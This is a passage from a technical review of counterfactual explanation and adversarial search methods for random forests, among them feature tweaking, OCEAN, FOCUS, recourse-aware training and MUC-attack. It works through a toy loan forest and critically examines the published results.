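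A larger tolerance can help by accident. With a tolerance of 10, tree 3's candidate becomes an income of 50 and a debt of 20, which also satisfies tree 2. B then gets an answer, but it requires a larger change, 25 instead of 18.0.

The formula also moves features that already meet the path's conditions. Someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 35 has tree 1's vote and needs one more. Tree 3's candidate lowers the debt but also lowers the income to 41, so it gains one vote and loses another. The only successful candidate cuts the debt to 19, a change of 16, although a debt of 30 would have been enough. An implementation that moves only the features that fail the path's conditions would find a debt of 29.

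For a forest, the solution that Tolomei and colleagues describe as exact is only the smallest change among the listed candidates, of which there is at most one per approving leaf. The method can be quick, even though the problem is NP-hard in general, because it never considers combinations of leaves.

### Advice for advertisers at Yahoo

Tolomei and colleagues tested the algorithm on Yahoo Gemini, an advertising network. They took 1,500 ads that a mobile app had shown within one month, each with at least 500 clicks, and measured how long people stayed on the page each ad linked to. An ad counted as high quality if the average stay was above the median of about 62.5 seconds. They trained three kinds of model on 80 per cent of the ads, and a random forest of 1,000 trees did best on the rest, with an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. The F1 score falls when a model misses high-quality ads or labels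 low-quality ads as high quality.

The forest used 45 features, such as the amount of text on the page, the number of links and images, and how well the page suited a phone. Some features recorded the ad's history, including the median stay over the previous 28 days. Tolomei and colleagues kept these in the model because they predicted quality well, but the algorithm did not change them, since an advertiser can't alter an ad's history.

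How many low-quality ads received any recommendation depended on the tolerance, measured here in standard deviations:

| Tolerance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads with a recommendation | 58.5% | 64.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 63.2% |

Applicant B's case shows how a larger tolerance can produce extra answers. The drop at the end probably comes from steps long enough to pass all the way through a narrow leaf box.

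For the main test, Tolomei and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.05, which left more than a third of the ads without advice. They generated up to three changed versions of each low-quality ad in the test set, and each version produced a list of recommendations to raise or lower particular features. Two members of an internal Yahoo team that helps advertisers design their messages rated each recommendation, and a third person settled disagreements. The raters judged 57.3 per cent of the recommendations helpful, 42.3 per cent unhelpful and 0.4 per cent impossible to carry out. About a quarter of the unhelpful ones would have done neither harm nor good.

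These figures give moderate support at best. The raters agreed 60.4 per cent of the time, and random labelling in the same proportions would have produced about 51 per cent agreement. The raters also judged only whether a change was likely to help. Nobody changed the ads in the experiment and measured whether people stayed longer.

The most common recommendation was to lower the ratio of text length to the number of links. Tolomei and colleagues took this as a sign that pages crowded with links put people off. But as they describe the feature, lowering it means less text per link, which contradicts their interpretation. Judging by its name, the feature may instead measure how much of the text sits inside links, which would fit their interpretation. Either way, someone still has to work out what a recommendation means for the page, even when it is correct about the model.

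*Generating actionable interpretations from ensembles of decision trees* (Tolomei and Silvestri, 2021) extended the algorithm from two classes to any number, so that it can look for a change from any class to any other. The method was evaluated on online advertising, healthcare, spam filtering and handwritten digits. The earlier paper had warned that it might not suit text or images, since changing a few words or pixels makes little sense as advice. Advice on how to change a spam filter's answer would also be most useful to spammers.

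### How much closer the other methods get

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*, had already complained that such models give no "actionable knowledge for a given instance". They used an integer programme to look for the easiest change. In the same year, Kantchelian and colleagues used much the same mathematics for the opposite purpose, helping attackers.

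Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, made this kind of search much faster with a program called OCEAN. The Cui programme needs a yes-or-no variable for every leaf and for every interval between a feature's thresholds. OCEAN has one for each level of each tree. The variable $\lambda_{td}$ is 1 if the changed input goes left at depth $d$ of tree $t$, and 0 if it goes right. A second set of variables, $y_{tv}$, traces the input's path through the tree. The root has the value 1, each node passes its value on to its two children, and at every depth

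$$\sum_{v} y_{t,\text{left}(v)} \le \lambda_{td}, \qquad \sum_{v} y_{t,\text{right}(v)} \le 1 - \lambda_{td},$$

where the sums run over the nodes at that depth. Since $\lambda_{td}$ is either 0 or 1, the whole value has to go the same way at each level, and it ends up in a single leaf. Further constraints make sure that some input can follow all the chosen paths at once. A full tree of depth 5 has 31 comparisons and 32 leaves but needs only five of the yes-or-no variables, so a forest of 100 such trees needs 500.

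Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with feature tweaking and with their own implementation of the Cui programme. They used forests of 100 trees with a depth of up to 5, looked for changes to 20 records per data set, and measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes.

| Data set | Feature tweaking: distance as a multiple of the minimum | Feature tweaking: time | Cui programme: time | OCEAN: time |
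|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 15.9 | 3.0 s | 28.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Credit card default | 10.2 | 29.4 s | 5.5 s | 1.3 s |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4.5 | 22.7 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| German credit | 4.8 | 16.3 s | 5.1 s | 1.2 s |
| Online news | 31.7 | 10.1 s | over 900 s | 3.0 s |
| Phishing sites | 1.4 | 11.0 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Spam | no valid change | – | over 900 s | 2.7 s |
| Student performance | no valid change | – | 69.6 s | 1.1 s |

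On these forests, feature tweaking was slower than OCEAN, and the changes it found were far larger than the minimum. A change 16 times larger than necessary would still flip the forest's answer, but it is a poor explanation of why someone was refused, because most of the change has nothing to do with the refusal.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces a version of this search based on constraint programming, which works directly with a short list of possible values for each feature. It compares this version with integer programming and two kinds of logic solver on ten data sets to establish when each is preferable.

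Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, written with Harrie Oosterhuis and Maarten de Rijke, took a different route and gave the forest a gradient. They replace each comparison with a smooth curve. A condition such as "income above $\theta$" no longer counts as simply true or false but gets the value

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma(x - \theta)}},$$

which rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold, more steeply the larger $\sigma$ is. Multiplying these values along a path gives the weight of its leaf. With $\sigma = 0.1$, applicant B has 0.12 of tree 1's vote, 0.18 of tree 2's and 0.10 of tree 3's. Raising B's income by 1 or cutting B's debt by 1 now adds about 0.02 of a vote, where the real forest would show no change at all. FOCUS can therefore use gradient descent, while the original forest decides at each step whether the prediction has flipped. The smooth copy may point the search in a poor direction,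 but it can't pass off a failed change as a success.

Lucic and Haned tested FOCUS on single trees, random forests and boosted trees, with four data sets and three distances. In the twelve random forest comparisons, FOCUS found significantly closer examples than feature tweaking in seven and more distant ones in two. Four of the seven closer results used cosine distance, which measures the angle between two records and favours small changes to many features. Feature tweaking found an example for every record in these forests, which is much better than it did at Yahoo or in Parmentier and Vidal's tests. The two sets of experiments used differently prepared data, and Lucic and Haned chose the tolerance to find as many examples as possible, so feature tweaking's performance seems to depend a good deal on the set-up. FOCUS does not guarantee that the example it finds is the nearest.

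### When a flip only exposes a weakness

The smallest change that flips the forest's prediction is also the one an attacker would want. Lucic and Haned separate adversarial examples from counterfactuals by intent, but they concede that either can be used for the other's purpose. We therefore can't use intent to judge whether a given flip makes a good explanation.

A forest gives an answer for every possible input, including combinations of features far from any training record. Parmentier and Vidal point out that its answers in such sparse regions tend to be arbitrary. If one of these regions is close to the applicant, the smallest change that flips the answer will land there. The flip is real, but it comes from a gap in the data rather than from anything the forest learned about good borrowers.

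To keep the search out of such regions, Parmentier and Vidal use an isolation forest, a set of randomised trees that separate training records from one another. Isolating an unusual record takes fewer splits than isolating a typical one. They train the isolation forest on records of the desired class and require the changed record to have a minimum average depth in it, set so that a tenth of the training data would count as outliers. This requirement is one more linear constraint, because OCEAN can describe the isolation forest in the same way as the original forest. The next table shows how the constraint affected the results.

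| Data set | Nearest changes that were plausible | Average cost, nearest change | Average cost, nearest plausible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 55% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Credit card default | 0% | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| COMPAS | 25% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| German credit | 25% | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Online news | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Phishing sites | 35% | 0.78 | 2.40 |
| Spam | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Student performance | 40% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

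On the credit card data, none of the nearest changes produced an input that resembled a typical member of the desired class, and a plausible change was almost 19 times as large. The search took roughly twice as long when the change had to be plausible.

Parmentier and Vidal deny that this is a trade-off between the size of a change and its plausibility, since a misleading target may not help anybody reach a goal. That seems right for a customer who wants to know what to do. But if a tiny, implausible edit turns a refusal into an approval, someone auditing the model has found a way a dishonest applicant could get a loan, and a plausibility constraint would hide it.

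The constraint also depends on the definition of an outlier. DACE, an earlier exact method from Kanamori and colleagues (2020), penalises changed records that lie far from their neighbours in the training data. When Lucic and Haned tested DACE on single trees and boosted models, it found examples for fewer than half the records in each of six tests. They couldn't run it on any of their random forests with the free version of its solver.

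### Features that a person cannot change

A plausible record can still be impossible for a particular person to reach. OCEAN handles this by constraining how each feature may change. It can fix a feature's value or allow it only to increase. In their experiments, Parmentier and Vidal fixed sex and did not let age decrease. Other constraints can require that one fact imply another, or limit the total time the changes take.

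Such constraints can leave no change to recommend. If applicant B cannot reduce a debt of 35, B will not get the loan at any income, and knowing this is more informative for B than any list of changes would be.

Lucic and Haned object to ruling features out in advance. Developers usually decide which ones to exclude, although what is feasible for one person may not be for another. Someone with several dependants may be unable to cut spending that a single person could. Excluding features also conceals part of the model. Nobody can become younger, but an applicant who learns that age affected the decision can contest its use. In the Yahoo experiment, past behaviour was among the forest's best predictors of ad quality, but the recommendations left it out by design. They showed advertisers what to do about a low rating but only partly explained the rating.

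For this reason, Lucic and Haned prefer to offer a "menu of options". In one case study, they used four different distance measures to search for counterfactuals for a person whom a random forest predicted would default on a loan. The search that minimised the sum of the absolute changes produced two large changes, raising a consolidated credit score by 62 and lowering the share of available credit in use by 58. Of the other searches, one raised the percentage of the person's accounts that carry a balance and another lowered it, yet both flipped the forest's prediction. A single counterfactual therefore can't show which way a feature pushes the prediction in general, or even for that person.

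Someone advised to improve their credit score can't set it directly, and whatever they do to raise it may well change other features too. A counterfactual search usually treats features as independent, so a person who follows its advice can end up with a different record from the one it found.

### Training a forest that gives people a way out

In *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024) train the forest so that a feasible change is likely to exist, instead of searching for one after training. "Recourse" here means a change that a person could make with reasonable effort to get a better decision. They measure effort by the feature that moves furthest in percentiles. With a limit of 0.3, someone may move up or down by at most 30 percentiles on any feature.

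Ordinary training chooses each split to separate the classes as well as possible. Kanamori and colleagues choose the split and the labels of the two new leaves to minimise

$$\hat{R} + \lambda\, \hat{\Omega},$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the share of training records that the tree misclassifies and $\hat{\Omega}$ is the share with no approving leaf within budget. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to recourse. For a single tree, a further step can relabel some refusing leaves as approving until the share without recourse falls below a chosen limit. For a random forest, they use the new rule to choose the splits in each tree. This makes recourse likelier but doesn't guarantee it, since the change that wins over one tree may lose another.

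To compute the best split efficiently, Kanamori and colleagues adapted a technique for training trees that resist adversarial examples, although their aim was almost the opposite. A robust forest should give the same answer after a small change to the input, while a forest with recourse should give a different one. A lender may well want robustness to changes that are easy to fake and recourse through changes that make a borrower more likely to repay. A forest can combine the two only if someone first decides which features belong in which group.

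The experiments used forests of 200 trees on four data sets about credit, reoffending and bail. These forests were about as accurate as ordinary ones on almost all the data sets and took about as long to train. The table shows the average size of the successful changes, then the share of changes that remained valid when changing one feature also changed others, according to a causal model the researchers estimated from the data.

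| Data set | Cost, ordinary forest | Cost, recourse-aware forest | Still valid, ordinary forest | Still valid, recourse-aware forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 32% | 65% |
| COMPAS | 0.30 | 0.23 | 60% | 72% |
| Credit | 0.29 | 0.17 | 67% | 96% |
| Bail | 0.76 | 0.42 | 17% | 54% |

The changed records were about as plausible as those from ordinary forests. For these results, Kanamori and colleagues searched for changes with feature tweaking because it is fast. This method misses some changes and makes others larger than necessary, so the absolute sizes it gives for the changes are probably too large for both kinds of forest.

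They also tried a simpler approach, training only on features that people can change. On the Credit data, this produced a forest that approved everybody, and so gave recourse to 100 per cent of applicants. The recourse rate alone is therefore not enough to judge such a forest.

### Whether the change still works after retraining

Paying off a debt can take months, and the lender may retrain the forest in the meantime. Suppose the new version of tree 2 approves debts of at most 19 instead of 20, with the other trees unchanged. If A followed the exact answer and cut debt to 20, the forest would refuse the loan again. The answer from feature tweaking, a debt of 19, would still work. The extra reduction of 1 provides a small safety margin, though a threshold of 18 would defeat it too. An exact search for the nearest flip provides no margin because it stops at the edge of the approval region.

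*RobustX* (2025), which introduces a software library for comparing methods that address this problem, gives a similar example of a model fine-tuned on slightly different data. Most such methods were not designed for forests. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), one exception is 2024 work on random forests and other ensembles, where the goal is to find a counterfactual that has a certain probability of remaining valid despite the randomness of retraining.

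Given the same training data, each new tree in a random forest is an independent random draw. Suppose that such a tree would approve a certain changed record with probability $p$. A new forest of 100 trees approves the record if at least 51 of them do. With $p = 0.51$, this happens about 54 per cent of the time, and with $p = 0.6$, about 97 per cent. A record that only just wins a majority may therefore have been approved by the luck of one training run. The search makes this worse because it looks for the nearest record that happened to win the vote. An integer programme could easily require 60 votes instead of 51, but the change to the record would be larger.

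*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies a related idea to any kind of classifier. Its method samples a set of plausible alternative models and generates changed records whose probability of being in the desired class, averaged across those models, meets a minimum set by the user. The user can change this minimum without retraining the generator.

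New data are harder to plan for than new random draws, because they can shift $p$ itself. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested six robust methods and two standard ones under eight kinds of model change, using neural networks on four tabular data sets. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change, and guarantees against small shifts in a network's parameters were little indication of how well a method would hold up after retraining. Such a guarantee is even less likely to help with a forest, where retraining can replace every tree.

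The same study found that robustness scores look too good unless one also considers how many people get an explanation and how large the changes are. To take an extreme example from the loan forest, the advice to earn 100 and owe nothing would still work after almost any retraining, but A would not learn from it that the present forest refused the loan because the debt was 4 too high.

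## How can a logic solver find the decisive features and a nearby adversarial example?

A counterfactual shows an applicant one way to get a different decision, but it doesn't identify which feature values were enough to produce the original one. In *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2022) find both those values and a nearby adversarial example with a logic solver, a program that decides whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. They give the solver the forest and the applicant's feature values, then add the condition that the forest makes the opposite decision. These conditions contradict each other, and the feature values involved in the contradiction determine the decision. The contradiction also guides the search for the adversarial example.

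### Conditions that cannot all hold

The simplest kind of logic solver handles satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT. It sets one variable to true or false, works out what follows, and goes back and tries the other value if it reaches a contradiction. It ends with either an assignment that satisfies every clause or a proof that none exists. A solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) also accepts arithmetic conditions such as "income above 50". Ma and colleagues use Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft.

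They illustrate the idea with four conditions on two numbers:

$$x > 1, \qquad y < 0, \qquad y > x, \qquad y > -3.$$

The first and third conditions together require $y$ to be above 1, while the second requires it to be below 0, so no pair of numbers satisfies all four. These three conditions contradict each other even without the last one, and such a group is called an unsatisfiable core. This core is minimal because removing any one of the three resolves the contradiction. Without $y > x$, for example, $x = 2$ and $y = -1$ would work.

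A minimal unsatisfiable core (MUC) isn't always the smallest core. If the last condition were $y > 3$, it would directly contradict $y < 0$, and those two would form a core. The first three conditions would still be a minimal core, because dropping any one of them would remove their contradiction. Technion's *HaifaHSmtMuc (HSmtMuc)*, a page about a tool that uses Z3 to extract minimal cores, also distinguishes minimal cores from minimum ones. When a problem has several minimal cores, Ma and colleagues compute only one to save time.

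### Why the forest had to refuse applicant A

To use the solver on a forest, one first writes the trees as formulae. A path from the root to a leaf becomes a series of comparisons joined by "and", together with the leaf's output. A tree is then a list of paths joined by "or". With $i$ for income, $d$ for debt and $v_3$ for the vote, tree 3 of the loan forest becomes

$$(i \le 40 \wedge v_3 = 0) \;\vee\; (i > 40 \wedge d \le 30 \wedge v_3 = 1) \;\vee\; (i > 40 \wedge d > 30 \wedge v_3 = 0).$$

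The formula for the whole forest, $R$, joins the formulas for all the trees with "and" and adds a condition that links the trees' outputs to the forest's prediction. The forests in the paper average the trees' class shares instead of counting votes.

For applicant A, the solver receives

$$R \wedge (i = 45) \wedge (d = 24) \wedge (\text{output} \neq \text{refuse}).$$

The forest refuses A, so these conditions can't all hold. Ma and colleagues treat the forest as given and let the core include only the conditions that set A's feature values. Both of them belong to it:

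- Without the condition on income, an income of 51 and a debt of 24 would lead to approval.
- Without the condition on debt, an income of 45 and a debt of 20 would.

A's only core is therefore income and debt together. Applicant B has two cores, income alone and debt alone, because either one guarantees the refusal. An income of 30 makes trees 1 and 3 vote to refuse B whatever the debt, and a debt of 35 makes trees 2 and 3 do so whatever the income. If the solver returns only income, B may wrongly conclude that the debt did not matter.

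A minimal core, also called an abductive explanation, is a minimal set of features whose values, held fixed, guarantee the prediction. Ma and colleagues overstate this when they describe the features in the core as those that "influence the prediction most", because a core does not measure how much each feature contributes. B's core contains income but not debt, although holding debt fixed would also guarantee the rejection. A core also doesn't show how many features have to change to reverse the prediction. A can win the loan by changing either of the two features in the core, while B has to change both income and debt.

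As written, the method also works only for inputs that the forest classifies correctly, because the formula requires an output that differs from the correct label. If the forest wrongly refuses a good borrower, its output already differs from the correct label, "approve", so there is no contradiction to analyse. Using the forest's own prediction instead of the label would fix this, and would matter most to people who were wrongly refused.

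### Is the core really minimal?

The technique comes from VARF, a tool for checking how well forests withstand small changes, which Nie, Shi and Huang (2020) presented in *VARF verifying and analyzing robustness of random forests*. They used minimal cores to explain a forest's robustness on a given input and to identify the features that contribute to it. Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to the prediction itself.

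But Z3 doesn't necessarily return minimal cores. Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski say in *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT* that it produces a core without trying to minimise it. Mitchener (2019), in *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs*, describes a setting that turns on minimisation, which is off by default. Ma and colleagues don't mention this setting or any other step that would make the cores minimal.

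The values listed in a larger core still guarantee the prediction, but the core may include features that the guarantee doesn't need. For B, the solver could return both income and debt. Unneeded features can be removed by dropping the conditions one at a time and running the solver again after each. If the contradiction remains, the condition stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. Dropping debt first leaves B with income, and dropping income first leaves debt. Without such a check, the paper's counts of decisive features are best read as upper limits on the number in a minimal core.

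Finding a minimal core can be hard in principle. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, prove that even recognising one is D<sup>P</sup>-complete for a random forest. This requires showing that the fixed feature values rule out every other answer, and that letting any one of them vary would allow a different answer. No method is therefore likely to be fast on every forest.

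The same researchers found minimal cores quickly in practice. They work with forests that count votes, so they need no arithmetic. Each interval between a feature's thresholds gets a true-or-false variable, because the exact value within an interval makes no difference. In the loan forest, income needs three of these variables, for values up to 40, from 40 to 50, and above 50. The majority rule becomes a condition on how many of the vote variables are true, and an ordinary satisfiability solver can handle the result.

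They tested this on forests of 100 trees with depths between 3 and 8, trained on 32 data sets. On a laptop, the average time per input was less than a second for all but three data sets. Most of the slowest cases had many classes.

### How many features decide a prediction

Ma and colleagues computed a core for every test input in six data sets and counted the features in it.

| Data set | Features in the data | Average number in the core | Share | Average time |
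|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 30 | 12 | 40% | 16.23 s |
| Bank loan | 11 | 3 | 28% | 1.98 s |
| Credit | 23 | 13 | 57% | 14.37 s |
| Heart disease | 13 | 7 | 54% | 0.68 s |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 4 | 44% | 0.53 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 105 | 13% | 70.41 s |

Ma and colleagues judge the explanations high quality, partly because the shares are low. On MNIST, the decisive pixels also lay around the digit's shape and never in the corners.

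The shares are weak evidence for this. MNIST has the lowest share, but a list of 105 pixels is hard to understand except as a picture. On the credit data, an applicant would learn that 13 of their 23 recorded values together led to the decision, but not which of them came close to changing it. Adding useless features to a data set would also lower the share without improving any explanation. Only the bank loan result, with three features out of eleven, is short enough for most people to remember.

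A stronger argument for cores is that they guarantee the model's answer for every input they fit, as long as the formulae describe the forest correctly. The forest will refuse anyone with A's income and debt, and if the data had thirty other features, none of them could change that. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that an explanation from a heuristic method can fit another input for which the model gives a different answer.

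Ma and colleagues needed much more time per input than Izza and Marques-Silva on most of their data sets, and it is hard to say why. The arithmetic for averaging class shares may be one reason. Forest size could be another, but Ma and colleagues state neither the number of trees nor their depth.

### Widening the search one core at a time

Engineers use unsatisfiable cores to find faults in circuits. They alter the parts named in the core until the contradiction disappears, and with it the fault. Ma and colleagues take over this idea of "breaking the core" for their search, MUC-attack. Instead of fixing every feature at its original value, they let each one vary within a range:

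$$R(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i} \left|x_i - x_i^{\text{org}}\right| \le \tau_i \wedge (\text{output} \neq y).$$

Here $x^{\text{org}}$ is the original input, $y$ is its class and $\tau_i$ is the largest change allowed in feature $i$. The attack then goes through these steps:

1. Set every $\tau_i$ to zero and run the solver.
2. If the conditions contradict each other, find a core and increase $\tau_i$ by a fixed step for every feature in it. Features that nobody can change, such as age, stay fixed.
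3. Repeat until the solver finds that the other class is within reach.
4. Draw random inputs from the resulting ranges and keep those that the forest puts in the other class.
5. Move each of these in a straight line towards the original input, as far as possible without losing the new class.
6. Start Opt-attack from the direction with the shortest distance, and let it look for a better one.

It makes sense to widen only the features in the core because, while their ranges stay the same, the contradiction remains whatever values the other features take. If B's core is income, no level of debt can lead to approval until the permitted income rises above 40.

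For applicant A, with steps of 1, both features are in the core in every round.

| Rounds of widening | Income allowed | Debt allowed | Can the forest approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 24 | no |
| 1 | 44 to 46 | 23 to 25 | no |
| 2 | 43 to 47 | 22 to 26 | no |
| 3 | 42 to 48 | 21 to 27 | no |
| 4 | 41 to 49 | 20 to 28 | yes, at a debt of 20 |

The last failed round proves that nobody whose income and debt are both within 3 of A's can get the loan, so any successful change must move at least one feature by more than 3. Opt-attack alone can't prove this, because it doesn't check every input in that range. Ma and colleagues use failed rounds only to guide the search, but could also report them as lower limits on the size of the change.

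The random draw in step 4 can miss the approved inputs. After four rounds, A's ranges contain approved applicants only where the debt is exactly 20. If debts can take any value, a random draw will almost certainly miss that one. The solver has already found at least one approved input by then, but the published algorithm doesn't add it to the sample. One more round of widening would lower the smallest permitted debt to 19, and about a tenth of the random inputs would then be approved.

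Suppose one of these has an income of 43 and a debt of 19.5. Moving it towards A's record brings it to an income of about 43.2 and a debt of 20, which is a Euclidean distance of 4.4 from A's record. Opt-attack can then adjust the direction until nearly all of the change is in debt and the distance approaches the true minimum of 4.

B's search takes longer and gives a worse result. At first, each round widens either income or debt, since each is a core on its own. Whichever core the solver returns, the search reaches the same stage, where income may rise by 11 and debt may fall by 5. After that, both features are in the core. Ten rounds later, income can reach 51 and debt can fall to 20, and approval becomes possible. The best change would be to an income just over 40 and a debt of 20, at a distance of 18.0. But this point lies on the edge of the permitted range, as do all the approved points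 with incomes up to 50, so a random draw will almost certainly find only approved applicants with incomes above 50. From there, Opt-attack moves to the other local minimum, at a distance of 20.6, and stays there.

For B, the choice of core therefore affects the explanation but not where the search ends. The step size affects the search much more. Ma and colleagues recommend the smallest possible steps, which keep the ranges tight but can leave even less of the approval region to sample from.

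Sometimes no adversarial example exists within the permitted limits. If B can't reduce a debt of 35, the search eventually reaches a core that contains only debt and has no range left to widen. The published algorithm would repeat that round forever. A practical version should stop there and report the core as proof that no permitted change will help.

### How close the adversarial examples are

Ma and colleagues compared MUC-attack with Opt-attack alone, using the same refinement settings for both. Opt-attack starts from up to 1,000 records of another class in the data set, while MUC-attack starts from random inputs inside the ranges it has found.

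| Data set | Distance, Opt-attack | Distance, MUC-attack | Time, Opt-attack | Time, MUC-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 14,943.58 | 8,312.92 | 46.69 s | 47.92 s |
| Bank loan | 25.46 | 7.75 | 37.61 s | 38.48 s |
| Credit | 23,522.53 | 628.82 | 160.22 s | 86.66 s |
| Heart disease | 8.38 | 7.55 | 7.92 s | 9.86 s |
| Breast cancer | 5.66 | 5.14 | 54.97 s | 30.28 s |
| MNIST | 387.35 | 36.53 | 69.78 s | 98.2 s |

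MUC-attack found closer examples on all six data sets, but the margin varied widely. It cut the average distance by 97 per cent on credit and by about 10 per cent on heart disease and breast cancer. Running times were roughly the same on the two loan data sets, but MUC-attack took 41 per cent longer on MNIST, although the paper describes the times as roughly the same. On MNIST, nearly all of MUC-attack's time went into finding the ranges and a starting point, and the refinement then took 4.91 seconds instead of 65.45.

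The credit figure is less impressive than it looks because the distance combines features in their original units, so one amount of money can outweigh all the other features. An average of 628.82 might be a small change to an account balance or an absurd change to another feature. A few records with very large changes could also account for much of the baseline's average, and the paper reports neither medians nor the number of inputs behind each average.

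MNIST is easier to interpret because all its features are pixels. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, no two images of this size could be more than 28 apart, so the researchers presumably used the usual scale from 0 to 255. In that case, MUC-attack's average change amounts to altering one pixel by about a seventh of its range, and Opt-attack's amounts to turning slightly more than two pixels from black to white.

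The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Opt-attack uses only the forest's outputs, while MUC-attack uses every threshold in the trees, which very likely gives it an advantage. Ma and colleagues say they outperform the state of the art, but other methods that use the trees' structure already existed, including the Kantchelian programme, the leaf-tuple attack and a method by Chen and colleagues, whose work they cite.

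The comparison includes none of these, so the results don't show how much larger than necessary MUC-attack's changes are. A tenfold improvement over a black-box attack, as on MNIST, may still leave a large gap from the smallest possible change, like the one Zhang and colleagues measured for Sign-OPT. The MUC-attack paper also doesn't report forest sizes, so readers can't tell whether an exact method would have been practical on the same forests.

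### Advice for loan applicant 405415

The paper's case study turns adversarial examples into reports for rejected loan applicants. For applicant 405415, it gives the advice from both attacks.

| Change to the application | MUC-attack | Opt-attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | −0.7% | −5.5% |
| Interest rate | +1.6% | +21.6% |
| Monthly instalment | −0.1% | −7.23% |
| Income | +0.18% | +4.4% |
| Length of the loan description | no change | −8% |

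Ma and colleagues consider the first report more helpful because its changes are smaller and easier to make. *基于最小不满足核的随机森林局部解释性分析* (2022) is a Chinese journal article from the same three universities with a very similar abstract. It calls such inputs counterfactual samples and presents the reports as suggestions for how people can improve their own situation. Neither Ma and colleagues' paper nor the Chinese article's abstract describes a test with applicants.

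An applicant would have trouble acting on the first report. Lenders normally set the interest rate, and someone who wants a loan has no obvious reason to ask for a higher one. The instalment isn't a separate choice either, because it follows from the amount, the interest rate and the repayment period. The figures in Opt-attack's report contradict each other. The instalment falls by 7.23 per cent and the loan amount by only 5.5 per cent, which can't happen if the interest rate goes up and the repayment period stays the same. MUC-attack's figures are consistent only for certain interest rates and repayment periods. The search lets people hold a feature constant, but it has no conditions that tie one feature to another or keep the changed record plausible.

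Some of the changes may also be unnecessary. In a forest, a change matters only if it moves a feature past a threshold. The point found for A before Opt-attack's refinement had an income of 43.2 and a debt of 20. A report based on it would advise A to cut debt by 17 per cent and income by 4 per cent. The lower income does not help the application and is left over from the random starting point. Refinement shrinks such changes but may not remove them completely, so the 1.6 per cent increase in the interest rate may be unnecessary too. To check, one could restore each feature to its original value in turn and see whether the forest still approves the loan. If it does, the report to the applicant should leave that change out.

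Even then, the applicant would mostly learn from the report how close the decision was. An income 0.18 per cent higher means 81 more for someone who earns 45,000. No sensible lending policy would depend on such an amount, and retraining the forest could easily move the thresholds by more. The result is valuable to someone auditing the forest, because it identifies an application whose outcome depends on negligible differences. The applicant would probably learn more from the core, which at least lists values that together were enough for the refusal.

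## Do these methods explain the whole forest or one prediction?

The advice to applicant 405415 concerns a single loan application, and most of the other searches also concern a single record. Yet Ma and colleagues write that one of these methods, the feature tweaking algorithm from Tolomei and colleagues, "focuses on the global explanation only". The remark appears in their review of related work, where they say that most adversarial theory concerns neural networks and name the algorithm as a contrasting method for random forests. They don't give a reason for calling it global.

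The remark affects how new Ma and colleagues' own work looks. They complain that methods based on feature importance often provide only local or only global explanations, and they present theirs as covering both. If feature tweaking is local, it serves the same purpose as MUC-attack, and comparing the two would have been more informative than the comparison with Opt-attack.

### One record in, one changed record out

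Feature tweaking can't start without a particular record. Tolomei and colleagues turn its result into advice by subtracting the original record $x$ from the changed record $x'$, feature by feature:

$$r_i = x'_i - x_i.$$

The sign of $r_i$ shows whether to raise or lower feature $i$, and its size shows by how much. Without an original record there is nothing to subtract. (Tolomei and colleagues do use the word "global", but only for the tolerance, because one value applies to every feature.)

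Different people also get different advice from the same forest. Suppose applicant C has an income of 49 and a debt of 29, and so has only tree 3's vote. With a tolerance of 1, feature tweaking gives these answers in the loan forest:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 24 | cut debt by 5 |
| B | 30 | 35 | none found |
| C | 49 | 29 | raise income by 2 |

A's advice would not get C the loan, and C's advice would not get it for A.

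Ma and colleagues describe adversarial analysis as the study of how a sample can be modified into a different class, which is a question about one sample. MUC-attack also takes one record and returns a changed version of it, so if MUC-attack isn't global, feature tweaking seems not to be either. The closely related Chinese journal article presents its counterfactual samples under the English title *Minimal-unsatisfiable-core-driven Local Explainability Analysis for Random Forest*.

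### How other researchers classify feature tweaking

Three of the MUC-attack researchers had worked a year earlier on *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, 2021). That paper calls an explanation local if it concerns how the model predicts for a particular instance, and global if it concerns how the model behaves generally. By that definition, feature tweaking is local.

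Other researchers also treat feature tweaking as a local method. Vilone and Longo's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes a large survey table that marks feature tweaking as local and inTrees, which extracts rules from tree ensembles, as global. The thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) discusses feature tweaking under the heading "Local Explanations for Tree Ensembles". *counterfactuals* (2023), which introduces an R software package, describes feature tweaking as a search that starts from one observation.

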